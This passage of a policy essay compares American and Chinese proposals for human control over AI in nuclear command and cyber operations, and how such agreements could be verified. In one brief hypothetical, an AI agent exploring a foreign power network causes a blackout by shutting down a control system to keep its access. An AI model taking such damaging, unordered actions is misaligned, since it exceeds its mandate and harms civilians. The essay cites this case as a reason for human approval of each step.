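|---|---|---|
| Sisson and Jiang, September 2026 | AI attacking nuclear command without a human order | the same attack on a human order |
| Colin Kahl, November 2025 | using AI to interfere with nuclear command, even on a human order | interference without AI |
| Jiang, May 2026 | attacking AI systems inside nuclear command, including by corrupting their data | attacks on parts that contain no AI |

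A ban on interference by any means would close all these gaps, but it would also take away an option that American planners may want. Jiang points out that the United States has pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy for years, using cyber and electronic attacks to stop missiles before launch. The September wording would restrict those planners very little, so Washington could accept it more easily, but it would reassure Beijing less.

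In his May paper, Jiang also raises the problem of cables and satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. He wants the two sides to discuss how to recognise and avoid them. Neither side can deliberately avoid attacking a cable if it does not know that the cable carries nuclear orders, but a country that identified such cables would give its rival a list of targets.

**Human authority over major cyberattacks.** Sisson applies the same rule to attacks on strategically important infrastructure, and Jiang wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as starting an attack. For example, an American officer might tell an AI agent to explore a Chinese power company's network, and the agent might cause a blackout by shutting down a control system to keep its access. A human would have started the operation without anyone ordering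 the blackout. To cover this case, the rule would have to require human approval for each damaging step as well as for the mission.

Automatic defences are harder still. Jiang warns that if one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. But requiring a person to approve every defensive step would make network defence too slow. A workable rule might let software block intruders on its own country's networks but require a person to approve any action that reaches into the other country's. Such a rule could go in the voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities that Xiao (2026) suggests in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

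Jiang fears that without a shared definition of meaningful human control, the two countries will use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. His May paper shows how that might happen. He writes that human control is meant to stop other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions, which secures the national leadership's "absolute control". By that standard, a leader who launches because of a machine's false report is still in control. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) identifies Communist Party-led control and deliberate ambiguity as defining principles of the Chinese debate. Agreeing to a precise definition would require Beijing to give up some of that ambiguity.

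### Other proposals, American and Chinese

In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl proposed that the two militaries notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, and promise never to fake each other's official communications. He would also require a person to approve any use of weapons during routine encounters between their aircraft or ships. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) likewise proposes that official talks cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, and address what should happen when one country's autonomous ship hits another's.

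Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua is more cautious about official military talks. In his chapter for Xiao and colleagues, he advises the two governments to deepen the principle they already share instead of rushing into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. Unofficial experts could do the detailed work first. He also wants the two governments to ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle. On the American side, Stokes (2025) had already urged Trump and Xi to bring in other nuclear powers. Jiang would include countries beyond the five recognised nuclear powers, and proposes that China approach Pakistan and the United States approach India.

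Jiang also proposes a gradual ban on unmanned vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, starting with the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea and ending in a global treaty. The ban is attractive because it would limit hardware. But satellite images cannot show what a drone is carrying, and Sun writes that it is often technically infeasible to tell nuclear from conventional delivery systems.

The proposals differ most on nuclear doctrine. American proposals mostly do not address it, while Jiang wants AI discussed together with nuclear posture. He reports that some Chinese experts think a no-first-use policy simplifies nuclear command and eases time pressure. That is only partly right, because such a policy does not rule out launch on warning.

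### A definition and one test of it

The American and Chinese glossaries of the Track II dialogue contain most of what a shared definition needs. One possible draft is this:

*People have meaningful control over a nuclear decision when those who make it, and those who assess the warning behind it,*

1. *have time to examine the evidence;*
2. *can check a machine's conclusion against information that has not passed through the same machine;*
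3. *can reject that conclusion without asking permission or risking punishment; and*
4. *have trained with the system, including on cases where it was wrong.*

The American experts in Brookings' glossary already require sufficient information and proper training, and the Chinese experts reject relying solely on sensors. Neither glossary mentions time or the power to refuse. Sun observes that people nominally in the loop often do little more than give formal approval, which is a reason to add the power to refuse.

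The 1983 false alarm at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet warning centre, is a good test case because there was a person in the loop and nearly all the facts are now public. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that on 26 September the centre's computer reported five American missiles at the highest level of confidence. Procedure required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack immediately, but he did not believe the warning.

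The centre fails on decision time, because the duty officer had to report an alarm immediately and had no time to examine it. It also does poorly on independent information. Had the missiles existed, they would have stayed below the horizon of the Soviet ground radars for several more minutes, so Petrov had to rely on the oddity of an attack with only five missiles. He had no formal power to refuse, and his superiors later reprimanded him, officially over his paperwork. The centre does well only on training, and mainly because of who was on duty. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system was new and distrusted it. A less knowledgeable, more obedient officer would have satisfied the Lima sentence by passing the alarm upwards.

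The time requirement would restrict launch on warning if it were applied strictly. On Blair's timeline, a president who waited for the radar data would have two to seven minutes left to decide. For this reason, both governments would probably accept the clause on training long before the one on time.

### Why software is hard to check

Arms control agreements usually rest on verification, which lets each side confirm that the other is complying. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base and count missiles and warheads. They would have little to count under a rule about AI. Two warning centres could have the same radars, desks and officers even if AI classified the signals in one and people did so in the other.

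Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". AI with military uses is found in both civilian and military networks, and even among military platforms it is extremely difficult to tell which ones contain it. He adds that the openness needed to prove compliance could expose weaknesses to spies. This risk is especially serious in nuclear command, because an inspector who learned enough to confirm how a system processes warnings might also learn how to fake one.

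Software can also be changed quickly. Suppose a country has 200 missile silos, ten of which violate an agreement, and inspectors open 25 at random. They have about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the sites are computers instead, and staff can reinstall the permitted program before the inspectors reach the room, the chance falls to almost zero.

Perry World House answers the worry that AI will soon make an agreement obsolete by pointing out that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would remain relevant for years. This does not address secret changes to software, but it does suggest writing rules about what people do, which are somewhat easier to verify than rules about code. A technician can replace a model overnight, but retraining hundreds of officers and rewriting their checklists takes months, involves many people and is harder to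 hide.

### What each side could show the other

The easiest step is to publish doctrine. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman repeated that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI models, and did not explain how a Chinese warning centre works. A useful statement would set a rule for a specific step, such as requiring two officers to examine the original sensor data before anyone reports an attack. A government could still lie, but it would have to train its own officers to break its published rule. Perry World House adds that because much AI comes from private companies, some of the standards for testing it are already public, and an agreement could refer to those without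 exposing a secret programme.

Kahl's proposal to exchange testing principles and documents, but not code, would go further. Each military might show the other how it approves a model for early warning, who can stop an update, and what happens after an error. The documents would describe the intended procedures, but the other side would have to guess how often staff follow them. Sun suggests logs that separate errors engineers can explain from those they cannot. Even if the logs stayed secret, shared categories would let the two sides discuss an accident in the same terms.

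Joint exercises would show more of what people do. Officers from both countries could sit in one room, receive an ambiguous warning from an imaginary third country, and decide whether to believe it. Observers could record how long each team took and whether anyone asked for the original data. Sun has proposed joint crisis simulations, and members of the Track II dialogue have already played such games in mixed teams. A government could coach its officers beforehand, but the coaching would at least teach them the safer procedure.

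A state can also review its own systems, as the United States did in its failsafe review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that Strategic Command and several other American defence and nuclear offices help assess AI before it spreads through nuclear command. Jiang wants both countries to strengthen such reviews and share the lessons they can discuss openly, including the use of parallel systems so that one failure does not disable everything. A review makes the country that conducts it safer even if its rival does not do the same, but it does much less to reassure the rival because the reviewers work for the government under review.

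Only technical inspection would produce direct evidence about software. One method uses a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program that changes if the program is altered. The host country would give inspectors the fingerprint of the approved version. On a later visit, inspectors would watch the host recalculate the fingerprint from the version in use and compare the two, without reading the program. A match would show that the file is the same, but inspectors still wouldn't know what the program does or whether a nearby warning centre runs a different one.

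Inspectors could more easily check hardware at the end of the process, such as a manual switch that a person must operate before any computer can reach the launch equipment. Even this check would reveal part of a command post's layout. It would also verify the promise that both countries are least likely to break, while leaving the warning stage unchecked. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* calls for internationally verifiable commitments on military AI. For early warning, however, nobody has yet described a verification method that two rivals would plausibly accept.

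### When restraint holds without inspection

Governments sometimes keep a promise that nobody can check, because breaking it would hurt them. Suppose that letting a machine launch nuclear weapons makes a country's retaliation more certain, which is worth 1 point to it, but adds a risk of accidental war that costs both countries 3. Software that lets a country launch sooner after a warning is worth 2 points to its owner, because more of its missiles would escape an attack, and costs the rival 3. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. In each cell the American result comes before the Chinese one:

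| | Both hold back | Only the United States adopts it | Only China adopts it | Both adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated launch | 0, 0 | −2, −3 | −3, −2 | −5, −5 |
| Faster warning | 0, 0 | 2, −3 | −3, 2 | −1, −1 |

The United States does better by holding back on automated launch, whatever China does. Its payoff is 0 instead of −2 if China also holds back, and −3 instead of −5 if China does not. The same is true for China. Neither has a reason to cheat, so an agreement could hold without inspectors.

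Faster warning works the other way. If China holds back, the United States gains 2 by adopting the software. If China adopts it, the United States loses 1 by adopting it too but 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries adopt the software and lose 1 each, though they would have preferred that neither adopt it.

Inspection can change the result if it catches cheating often enough. Let *p* be the chance that the rival discovers the new software and adopts its own, which leaves both at −1. A country that cheats can then expect

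2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

Cheating is not worthwhile when *p* is above two-thirds. The silo inspections described earlier would exceed that threshold, but the software inspections would fall far below it.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) combines both halves of the table in one policy. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, he thinks the dangers of reducing human involvement in launches probably outweigh the benefits, but he wants the American military to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. An agreement that banned only automated launch would not prohibit anything he wants.

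The table also shows when the safer promise could fail. If China came to believe that American sensors could find nearly all its launchers, it might value guaranteed retaliation at 4 points instead of 1. Automating would then be worth 1 point to China even if the United States held back. The ban on automated launch depends partly on each side's confidence that its forces would survive an attack. Warning software that only reduced false alarms would make both countries safer, and each would want the other to have it.

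### The case against an agreement

Sceptics expect China to cheat, and point to the 2015 agreement in which Xi and President Barack Obama promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. CNAS, which favours talks, accepts that Beijing's record on that deal is poor. But China stood to gain from commercial hacking, much as a country would gain faster warning of an attack by breaking a limit on warning software. A country that broke a ban on automated launch would expose itself to a new danger. The precedent is therefore a good reason to reject an unverified limit on warning software, but a weaker reason to reject a ban on machines starting a nuclear war.

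In an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Sheena Greitens asks the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz whether promises to keep humans in the loop are credible or merely tactical, given how hard they are to check. Promises about the decision to launch have some credibility even without inspectors, because keeping them is in each state's own interest. For the steps before that decision, the difficulty of checking that Greitens raises is the main weakness of every proposal so far.

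The second worry is that the United States would lose its advantage. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China, according to Baptista and Chen, and American forces have used AI in recent wars while China's remain untested. Critics also expect Washington to obey an agreement more faithfully than Beijing would. CNAS replies that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. That is reassuring, but it also means the agreement would change little on the American side. A limit on warning software or on using AI to hunt launchers would change more, and the critics' objection to such a limit is much stronger.

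Others suspect that Beijing would use talks to loosen controls on advanced chips. Their suspicion has some basis, since Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. With meetings in May, September, November and December 2026, a one-month pause before each would have ruled out new controls for a third of the year. So far the talks have not prevented new controls, since Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. The risk would be smaller if military officials, not the trade teams, negotiated the nuclear rules.

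An agreement could also create false comfort. If leaders celebrated a ban on automated launch, they might pay less attention to mistaken warnings and exposed launchers, which AI Frontiers would consider the more realistic danger. Governments should make clear that such a ban is narrow, though they rarely admit such limits just after signing an agreement.

Turning the text into a legally binding treaty would make it harder for a new president to discard than Biden's memorandum was, and would give American and Chinese officers a rule to cite against their own planners. But a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and it would not let either country see more of the other's software. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, and suggested a moratorium on crossing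 critical technical thresholds instead. A moratorium would be quicker to agree on, but it would still require a way to detect when a country had crossed a threshold.
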